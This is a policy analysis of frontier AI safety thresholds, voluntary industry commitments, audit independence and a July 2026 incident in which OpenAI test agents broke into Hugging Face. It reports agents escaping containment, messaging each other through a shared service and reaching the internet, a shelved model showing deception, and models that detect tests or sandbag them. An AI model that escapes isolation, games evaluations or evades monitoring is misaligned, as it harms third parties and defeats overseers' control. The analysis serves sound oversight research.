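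| Developer | Threshold for cyber capability | Numbers in it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical levels | None in the Critical definition | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee oversees |
| Anthropic | No separate one in its main policy | None for cyber; some for AI research | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | A Critical Capability Level | None in the general definition | The company |

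METR found that some smaller developers use more numbers. The policies of xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, though xAI says only that it "may utilize" its thresholds. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible while the science is still developing.

Every decision-maker in the table works for the company or sits on its board. Anthropic's policy adds some checks. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a risk report if a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. The policy also requires outside review when a report on a model that has crossed the AI research threshold omits too much for readers to assess the risk properly. The trust can request a review at other times. For most reports, though, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final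 decision.

The two companies also seem to be moving away from fixed thresholds. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic's first policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. The current version instead asks developers for a "strong argument" that their models are safe, because Anthropic thinks nobody can yet specify the right evaluations far in advance. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly calls for structured safety documentation before certain types of major training run continue. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that goal aspirational.

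An argument can include evidence that a single score would miss, which is an advantage when models change this fast. But an argument is harder for an outsider to check, and two reviewers could easily disagree about whether it is strong enough. Anthropic's policy acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it concludes that third parties should probably decide which arguments are adequate.

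Anyone enforcing these policies would first need to identify which document applies. OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal compliance. It uses legal thresholds for training computation and may define catastrophic risk differently from the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also addresses SB 53's definitions in a separate document.

### Recent results side by side

Scores on the same benchmark in two system cards may not be comparable if the companies used different tools, safeguards or numbers of attempts. The companies' conclusions from recent testing are even harder to compare, because they describe different properties and often aren't numbers.

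Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) mainly assesses whether Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" might act against their developer's intentions. It states its conclusions in words, describing expected harm from known misbehaviour as "low" and severe hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere as "very unlikely". One reader could take "very unlikely" to mean a 1 in 20 chance, while another could take it to mean 1 in 10,000.

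Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes the company's goal of developing an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty. The bounty pays people for the jailbreaks they find. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with bounties it ran between 20 April and 11 September 2026. It declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. The bounties are a sensible benchmark because the outsiders were trying to win money. But the goal covered only filters for chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic itself judged whether its findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the outsiders'.

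| Result | Property | What the developer published | What a comparison would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Astra, September 2026 | Cyber capability | Meets "Critical" | Scores, test conditions and the exact location of the line |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5, August 2026 | Tendency to act against its developer | Severe hidden misalignment "very unlikely" | A probability and a shared definition of severe |
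| Anthropic's weapons filters, October 2026 | Safeguards | Internal testing matched or beat the bug bounty | The success rate of the same attacks on each company's filters |

A customer can't tell from any of these results whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models are more secure. The British and American test of Kimi K3 in July was more useful for such comparisons because it used a named benchmark and gave confidence intervals, but it covered a Chinese model.

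### Protecting the weights and stopping a run

For the weights, the most common yardstick is RAND's scale. Between SL1, for amateurs, and SL5, for a state's top-priority operations, it has three levels, each described by the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

- SL2: professional criminals looking for an easy target.
- SL3: organised cybercrime groups and insiders.
- SL4: ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies.

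RAND describes the attacker at SL4 as an operation comparable to 100 experts working for a year with up to $10 million, and at SL5 as one comparable to 1,000 experts with $1 billion. If a tester hired ten good hackers for a month and they failed, that would be weak evidence about what 100 could do in a year with a government's help. Assessors therefore have to rely largely on checking whether the developer has taken the measures RAND recommends for each level.

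Anthropic's policy mentions SL4 only in its recommendations for the whole industry, for models that could help develop new chemical or biological weapons and those that could automate AI research. Anthropic declines to follow these recommendations unconditionally on its own. It argues that if careful developers stopped to improve their security while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. For models that could automate AI research, its own plan includes ambitious security research and detailed logs of all important AI development work. These measures could be valuable, but they don't commit the company to a particular security level.

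How quickly a developer can stop a model is much easier to measure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review between stages. During research, the company relies mostly on containment and monitoring because it can't yet count on a model to behave well. The best-known figure is for Control Room, a system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds.

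OpenAI's *Control Room* specifies that the 35 seconds begin when someone decides to intervene. The delay comes from temporarily stored permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the November document. The system works on the servers that run the model, so it doesn't rely on each researcher to write a stop function. If Control Room fails, model output also stops.

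An incident on 20 September shows why it matters when the clock starts. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an agent in training reached the internet, and that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query. A staff member acknowledged the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff took about two and a half hours to end it by hand. Control Room should make stopping a run much faster, but a measurement that starts with the decision to stop leaves out the time people take to notice a problem and make that decision.

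In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave targets for those earlier steps. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If every step took its full time, a model could keep running for an hour and 35 seconds after the activity was first detected. OpenAI has since added an automatic stop for jobs that reach the internet, which should be much quicker when it works.

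The 35-second limit is close to a quantified criterion, because an inspector could order a stop and time how long the model kept producing output. To turn this into a legal standard, a regulator would have to specify how many jobs to test, whether every one must stop in time, and who conducts the test. It would also need a separate limit for detection. Stopping the output doesn't undo what the model has already done, such as starting a program on someone else's computer.

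OpenAI also estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. That is a lot, but it doesn't show how well the monitoring works. A better measure would be the share of violations it catches when testers plant them, along with the number of false alarms.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's clearest use of its own standards in 2026 was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty keeping to authorized tasks.

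This is good evidence that a company's own tests can affect an expensive decision, and that internal safety reviews do not always approve the product. OpenAI gave up a planned release while its competitors were launching new models, and no American law appears to have required it to.

But the reported account doesn't include the tests, the model's scores or the score it needed. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It may have passed the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, or OpenAI may have changed the tests or accepted a smaller improvement. Outsiders can't tell which without the criteria for both decisions. Another developer could also have released a similar model without breaking any public rule, as long as it followed its own published framework.

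Anthropic made a comparable decision on 30 November, delaying its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could wait longer if it was "not satisfied" with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The announcement gave a date for reconsidering the release, but outsiders cannot measure whether the company is satisfied.

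### What can make a score misleading

Even a precise, public threshold would be only as reliable as the test used to apply it, and cyber tests go out of date quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). At that pace, a test can become saturated within months, meaning the best models solve nearly every task and the test can no longer distinguish between them. On a 40-task test, the 95% confidence intervals for scores of 38 and 40 overlap, so the tester couldn't be confident that the higher-scoring model was better.

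When a test is saturated, meaning new models all score near the maximum, the effect on a legal pass mark depends on what the test measures. If a law required extra safeguards for models above a certain cyber score, every new model would need them, even though some would be much more dangerous than others. If a law set a minimum score for safeguards, every new model would pass. A legislature could address this by letting an agency replace the test's tasks on a schedule. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly solves the problem by asking developers to define at least one measurable level of risk that their model hasn't reached yet.

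Weak elicitation is harder to spot. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and a tester who provides poor tools or too little time will get a score that is too low. METR found commitments on elicitation in only seven of the twelve company policies it compared. The possible gap between a model's score and its real ability has also grown as developers have learned to combine many copies of a model. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and cited this as a reason for strict controls during research. A cyber test that runs one agent for an hour could miss most of what such a group could do.

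A pass mark would make this worse if a low score brought lighter duties, because a developer could lower its score without falsifying anything, by putting less effort into the test. Tests of safeguards have the same problem, since weak attackers make the defences look strong. A legal test would therefore have to set a minimum level of effort, including tools, attempts and computing power, and probably have outsiders try to beat the developer's result. Anthropic's comparison with its bug bounty is a voluntary version of this check.

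Cheating can distort a score too. In the September incident, the agent got around a network restriction and questioned an outside chatbot. If this had happened in an evaluation, the score would have partly measured the chatbot's knowledge. In the July test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but used a shared internal service as a message board, as 日本時事新聞 describes. This affects the statistics as well as security. The calculation that turns a 10% success rate into a 65% chance of at least one success over ten attempts assumes that the attempts are independent, which they aren't if the agents share notes.

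Cheating usually raises a model's score on the assigned task, so under a capability threshold it might trigger safeguards that a score without cheating would not. But a regulator who simply deleted those runs would be making a mistake, because a model that breaks out of its test has shown a dangerous ability that the test wasn't designed to measure. A sensible rule would require the tester to keep complete logs, score the task without the forbidden help, and report the breach separately.

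The hardest problem is a model that recognises when it is being tested and behaves differently. Anthropic's August report lists this among its limitations, warning that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". Suppose that a law limits dangerous answers to 5%. A model gives them in 1% of conversations that it takes to be tests and 10% of the others. It recognises 80% of the real tests, but mistakes only 5% of ordinary conversations for tests. Its rates of dangerous answers are then:

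- in testing: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%
- in ordinary use: 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% ≈ 9.6%

The model passes the test easily, although its rate in ordinary use is almost twice the legal limit. A larger test would narrow the interval around 2.8%, which would only make the regulator more confident in the wrong number. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of its hacking skills and so stay below a capability threshold.

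Testers can reduce this problem by making tests look more like ordinary use, or by checking a sample of real conversations after release. Checking conversations raises privacy questions, and it can't help with a model that is too dangerous to release. A legal standard could still use a fixed test, but it would need a way to reopen the result if a model's behaviour in use didn't match its score.

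## What have companies promised, and have they kept it?

Frontier developers have made joint promises as well as writing their own safety policies. The three most relevant in the United States date from 2023, 2024 and 2026. Most large American developers have published the documents these agreements called for. It is much harder to tell whether they have kept their security promises, because none of the agreements sets a level of security that a company must reach.

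### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined on 12 September, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) mentions an earlier meeting on cybersecurity threats that officials held at the companies' request.

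Three of the eight commitments dealt directly with security. The companies promised to:

- test models before release, using both their own staff and outsiders, for risks that included cyber attacks and biological weapons;
- invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders, to protect unreleased model weights;
- encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities.

The rest covered sharing information about risks, labelling AI-generated content, reporting what models can and can't do, researching risks to society, and using AI on major social problems.

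Companies made a fairly specific promise about model weights. They would limit access to staff whose jobs required it and run a programme to detect insider threats. An inspector could check whether the programme existed, but the promise didn't cap the number of people with access or describe an attacker that the defences had to stop. A company that gave 50 people access and one that gave 5,000 could both claim to have kept it.

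The commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than those already on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. That threshold was a sensible way to avoid burdening small companies in 2023, but by 2026 it covered many cheap models that were not at the frontier.

Enforcement was vague from the start. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2023), noted that some of the promises called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology. In an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2023), White House chief of staff Jeff Zients said the government would use "every lever" it had, but added that "we do need legislation". NPR found no exact plan for holding a company to account.

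### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In Seoul in May 2024, companies went further, promising to publish safety policies for frontier models by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Each policy had to set thresholds at which the company would consider a severe risk intolerable unless the risk was reduced. If a company couldn't keep the risk below its threshold, it promised not to develop or release the model.

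The commitment not to proceed is stronger than anything in the 2023 text. But each company sets its own threshold for intolerable risk, and a company that sets it very high may never have to stop.

Twenty companies eventually signed the commitments. METR counted twelve published policies in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, so eight signatories had nothing on its list. Some of the eight may not think they train frontier models, which the commitments largely let them judge for themselves. xAI brought only a draft to the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but didn't publish it until August 2025, after that deadline had passed.

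Whether Google kept its Seoul commitments is harder to settle. The company opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published safety information about three weeks later. It explained the delay by calling the first version "experimental". Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments, while the company maintained that it was honouring them. If a model isn't "released" until its developer drops the word "experimental", the developer can choose when its duties begin. A rule could avoid this dispute by making those duties begin when anyone outside the company can use the model.

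### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Elon Musk signed for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Dario Amodei for Anthropic, while OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon had signed the 2023 voluntary commitments but didn't sign the accord.

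Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces or summarises most of the short text. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors the abilities and alignment of its models during training and after release, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats.
2. **An internal team.** Staff with enough authority make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
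3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The text states that "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. The only figure it contains is the number of layers.

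The most important words in the accord may be "operating as intended". The internal team has to ensure that controls meet this standard and the outside auditor has to assess whether they do, as the passages in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* confirm. But the company decides what it intends. If its policy is to review one in every thousand test runs for signs of a break-in, and it does so, an auditor can truthfully report that the control operates as intended. The accord doesn't require the auditor to judge whether one in a thousand is enough.

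One clause does describe a result, requiring companies to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ...". Mascellino connects this wording to the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had already disclosed. Taken literally, the clause would be a very strict criterion because it allows no break-ins.

It would also be close to impossible to guarantee. Suppose that a developer runs a million tests in a year and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of ending in a break-in. The chance of at least one is

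1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

or 63%, although the developer's controls work 99.9999% of the time. Controls have certainly failed before. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that leading laboratories already had guardrails against cyber attacks, and that the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. A workable standard would need to specify a maximum rate of failure, or the exact isolation that a test requires. A promise of zero sounds tougher, but everyone involved has a reason not to take it literally.

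Deutscher also points out that the companies had adopted several of the practices before they signed. OpenAI, for instance, already had a board committee overseeing safety. A company could therefore "implement" parts of the accord without changing anything. Writing down existing practices is still useful because it makes abandoning them a little more embarrassing.

### The first deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published on X a schedule it had agreed on with the companies. The table follows *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), which lists Musk's company as SpaceX instead of xAI.

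| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether a team exists |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Whether the company has announced them |
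| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | Whether it met, if the company discloses this |

The dates make the accord much easier to track, since a company that hasn't hired an auditor by New Year's Day will clearly have missed a deadline. But the commitments cover teams, documents and meetings, and the last is only an aim to hold a meeting. None of them depends on how well a model's safeguards or containment perform.

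An auditor hired on 31 December would start a month before the company had to have any minimum standards to audit. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so the first results could take a long time even if every company meets the schedule.

Reports differ on whether the deadlines are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them "binding" but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan calls the pledges voluntary, which seems more accurate because no one has announced a penalty.

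The schedule comes from the White House's AI task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. If the period runs from that day, it ends on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last of the companies' deadlines.

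*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is responsible for building a system through which laboratories can warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The president's science advisers will write a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability". Participants in the first meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules.

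### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that no one announced an enforcement mechanism. In practice, a company that breaks its promise can expect criticism but no penalty under the accord itself. It might still face consequences under another law, and its promises may matter as evidence in court.

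*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the president also compared the document to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Courts usually settle disputes over a constitution, but the accord doesn't name anyone to decide whether a company has complied. If OpenAI thought its board committee was independent and the White House disagreed, there would be no procedure for resolving the dispute.

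Trump argued for self-policing on the grounds that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into. This is partly true, since developers know their own systems best. But CAISI's tests of unreleased models suggest that outsiders can do useful work when developers give them access.

Moral pressure has some value, especially when it comes from a government that buys AI and controls its export. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned all the companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated". A company's lawyers would take that warning seriously, but the warning as Stan quotes it doesn't specify how many hours count as a delay, whereas the state reporting laws at least set deadlines.

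The signatories disagree with the White House about how much the accord settles. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed to consider the main job done when he announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### Guidance in the meantime

Several organisations have tried to fill in the details that the joint promises leave out. The oldest is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created days after the first White House commitments. Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* lists the Forum's aims, including developing best practices and sharing information with lawmakers, academics and others. The Forum has since published papers on evaluating cyber abilities and on testing models securely. In 2025 its members also agreed to share information with each other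 about vulnerabilities and threats, which partly keeps one of the 2023 promises.

The Forum's members fund it, and it has no power to punish them. This makes it a good place to exchange methods, since companies are more willing to discuss mistakes with a body that can't fine them. But it is less likely to set a minimum standard that one of its own members would fail.

The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, also offered advice in an October 2026 post on technical best practice. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, has set minimum conditions for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. Neither can require an American company to follow its advice.

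Conditions for evaluators also don't measure how secure a model is. A condition that testers get at least 30 days with the final version of a model, for example, would be precise and easy to check, but a developer could meet it and still release a model that failed every test. Such conditions would make a score more trustworthy, but someone would still have to decide which score is good enough.

Standards for AI audits are also starting to emerge. Deutscher describes AIUC-1, a framework for AI safety audits from the start-up AIUC, which took advice from AI companies and more than 250 executives at large American corporations. The framework mainly suits businesses that buy or sell AI agents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for the developers themselves, from a time-limited audit of a single system to continuous checks designed to catch deliberate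 deception. The levels describe how thorough an audit is, so a company could be audited at the highest level and still get a very poor result.

Best practice becomes a measurable requirement only when someone replaces its vague terms with conditions that can be checked. "Isolate the test environment" leaves room for argument about how much isolation is enough, whereas an inspector can check a log to verify that "no traffic may leave the test network during the run except to the addresses on this list." The containment guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA comes fairly close to this precision in places, but it is also voluntary.

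### What happened when researchers graded the promises

The most direct test of the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025). They wrote a detailed rubric for the eight commitments and graded all 16 signatories on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%.

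The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The other five must therefore have averaged about

(17% × 16) / 5 ≈ 54%

so the companies that disclosed something on this topic did about as well as the average company did overall. The very low average mostly reflects the eleven that got no credit at all.

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that earned a point. A company with a zero may still protect its weights well and prefer not to explain how. There are good security reasons to withhold the details, but they don't justify complete silence. A company can disclose that an outside firm tested its defences, and what level of attacker the firm imitated, without helping a thief much. The researchers recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

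The policies that companies wrote after Seoul did worse still. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded twelve of these policies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governing the company to ensure this work is done. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

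Nearly all the companies had the same three weaknesses:

- they didn't set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept;
- they didn't specify the capabilities that would make them pause development;
- they had no systematic way to look for risks that nobody had thought of yet.

The missing risk limits matter most for a quantified standard. A limit might be a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that a model contributes to an attack that kills more than 50 people. The state laws don't set one either. Showing that a model met such a limit would be very hard, because nobody has enough data on AI catastrophes to estimate a rate that low. Nuclear regulators estimate similarly small probabilities by combining the failure rates of many parts, but those parts are much better understood than frontier models.

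The study also calculated that a company would score 52% if it copied the best practice on each criterion from any of the twelve policies. Even the highest scorer could gain 17 percentage points this way. But the other 48 points depend on practices that no company had fully written into a policy, so peer pressure alone probably won't produce them.

Someone who doubts that methods from aviation or nuclear power suit AI could reasonably reject the criteria and discount a low score. The criteria's weights also involve judgement, and different ones might change the ranking. But reweighting seems unlikely to turn 35% into a good result or add risk limits that the policies lack.

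The winter 2025 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, a broader assessment, gave a similar impression. Its highest grade was a C+, given to Anthropic and OpenAI. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI. Its panel of experts graded general safety practices as well as published policies, so the grades aren't directly comparable with either study's findings.

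All of these gradings came before the incidents of 2026, which give some reason to doubt them. OpenAI had the best score for keeping its White House promises, but the following year its models broke into Hugging Face. Basu and Duball both cite a New York Times report that company executives had dismissed internal security warnings months earlier.

OpenAI's 83% score may have been accurate. Researchers graded public disclosures about eight promises, none of which specifically covered keeping a model under test away from other people's computers. OpenAI may well have disclosed more than its competitors and still had a serious weakness in its containment. But a reader who took the score as a measure of the company's safety would have been badly misled.

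Grading companies on their documents can also distort what they write. A company can raise its score by adding a careful section on insider threats, whether or not it changes its security practices, while another may have excellent defences that it never describes. Someone has to inspect their actual security to tell them apart.

### How independent is the outsider?

Under the accord, a company has to "partner with" an independent auditor or evaluator, but the text doesn't define independence. Evelyn Aswad, a law professor, raised questions about the independence of such evaluators in an October 2026 article for the online journal *Just Security*.

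Illinois has dealt with many of the same issues in its law on frontier models, and the comparison makes the gaps easier to see.

| Issue | White House accord | Illinois law, audits from 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The company | The company |
| Financial ties | The auditor must be "independent", which the text doesn't define | Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result |
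| Access | Not specified | All materials that the auditor reasonably needs |
| Who sees the findings | A committee of the company's board | The public gets a summary and a redacted copy |
| What the auditor checks | Whether controls operate "as intended" | Whether the company complied with the law and its own framework |
| Timing | Hire by 31 December 2026; no date to finish | Every year |

The accord also lets a company choose between an "auditor" and an "evaluator", which can be quite different jobs. An evaluator typically tests a model, for example by trying to break its safeguards. An auditor typically examines records and interviews staff to find out whether a company does what it claims. A thorough review would need both, but a company could choose only the one less likely to find the problems it is worried about.

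The obvious threat to auditors' independence is that the companies they audit pay them. Only six companies have signed, so an audit firm that loses one of them as a client loses a sixth of the market the accord creates. It may also fear that the other five will hear it is difficult. Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't remove this pressure, because the company can still hire a different auditor the next year. A government body could assign auditors to companies, or pay the auditors from a fund that all the companies contribute to.

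Relying on developers for access is a subtler kind of dependence than relying on them for money. METR, for instance, doesn't charge developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free use of their models. An organisation that mainly studies unreleased models has a lot to lose if a developer stops sharing them, and this can affect how it words a report even if the developer never makes a threat. A legal right of access would help, since the tester would no longer need to stay on good terms with the company.

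A board committee's independence can be just as doubtful. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can in effect choose the directors who will sit on its committee. Even if they are all honest, competent and free of business ties to the company, they would be opposing the person who can replace them if they recommended delaying an important model.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, has some experience of this problem. The board published its open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), on 1 October, two days after the accord. Meta pays for the board through a trust, which makes it harder for the company to cut off funding after an unwelcome decision. But Meta also set the limits of what the board can decide, so the board is not fully independent.

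An independent auditor would still need a standard to measure against. Laboratories that test cars can work for manufacturers without causing much concern, largely because the head injury limit is public and another laboratory can repeat the test. AI has no such limit, so an auditor has to use more judgement, and a client could try to influence each judgement. A clear standard would therefore reduce how independent an auditor needs to be.

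### Quick to change, difficult to break

The best argument for voluntary commitments is that they can change as fast as the technology. The Joint Commitment appeared about two months after the Hugging Face breach became public and included a clause on models that hack into other systems. A statute would almost certainly have taken longer, and Congress hasn't agreed on one. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson described the principles in an earlier House report on AI as "rendered obsolete" by technological change.

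In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the commitment as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and, in many ways, a positive step. Londono also thinks it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

There is decent evidence that promises can also make laws easier to pass. The 2023 commitments covered testing and the protection of weights, and about three months later Biden's executive order required companies to report on both. The Seoul commitments included publishing safety policies, which California, New York and Illinois have since made compulsory for large developers. Legislators probably found it easier to require what the leading companies were already doing, and the companies had less reason to object.

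The reporting duty in Biden's executive order lasted less than 15 months before Trump rescinded the order. The state laws are more durable, but they carry over the main weakness of the Seoul commitments, which is that each company writes its own thresholds.

Critics consider self-regulation inadequate. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The race matters because a company that spends six months strengthening its containment may lose customers to one that doesn't. The accord does nothing to prevent this if both companies can claim to have robust controls.

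The vaguest promises are almost impossible to break. The newest example is the Dumfries House Principles, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and others signed in December after negotiations started by King Charles III. In the ten principles, developers promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse notes that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Even if they did, a company whose model broke into a hospital's computer systems could still claim that it had designed the model to be safe.

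The companies have used the flexibility of voluntary commitments mainly to avoid numbers, though it ought to make numbers easier to try out. Defenders of flexible promises could answer that a precise promise made in 2023 would probably have been the wrong one, because nobody then had a good test for a model that works with thousands of copies of itself. This is a fair argument against fixing a number in a treaty or an act of Congress, but it is much weaker against putting one in a voluntary commitment, which the companies can revise whenever they meet.

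The six signatories could change this without waiting for a law. Each must have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. A company could publish the maximum time it takes to stop a model after an alert, the class of attacker its weights are protected against, and the share of planted break-in attempts that its monitoring must catch. It could also ask its new auditor to test those figures. The schedule doesn't require any of these steps, or even that the companies publish their standards.

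## Why did the Hugging Face break-in escape the reporting laws?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. California's SB 53 was the only state law on frontier models in force at the time, and its reporting duty arguably didn't apply. The public found out because Hugging Face detected the break-in and OpenAI then chose to disclose that it had come from its agents.

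### From a cyber test to another company's servers

The agents were copies of OpenAI models that could work on a long task with software tools. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent received flawed software and had to produce a working attack on it. OpenAI ran the models without the safeguards that block dangerous cyber work in its public products, because it wanted to measure the models' full capability. It relied on containment to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, away from each other.

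Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The 27 June alert appears in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training left messages for each other and reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents | On-call staff, who decided that the evaluation needn't stop |
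| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service | OpenAI's security team, which repaired the service |
| 8 July | With the cyber tests running again, agents regained contact with each other and with the internet | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 11–12 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it | The public |
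| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests | OpenAI's security team |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement | The public |

People at OpenAI had seen the main warning signs about six weeks before the attack, but they weren't always the ones making decisions. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know that agents had been passing messages to each other, so they treated the outage as an ordinary security problem, and the tests resumed.

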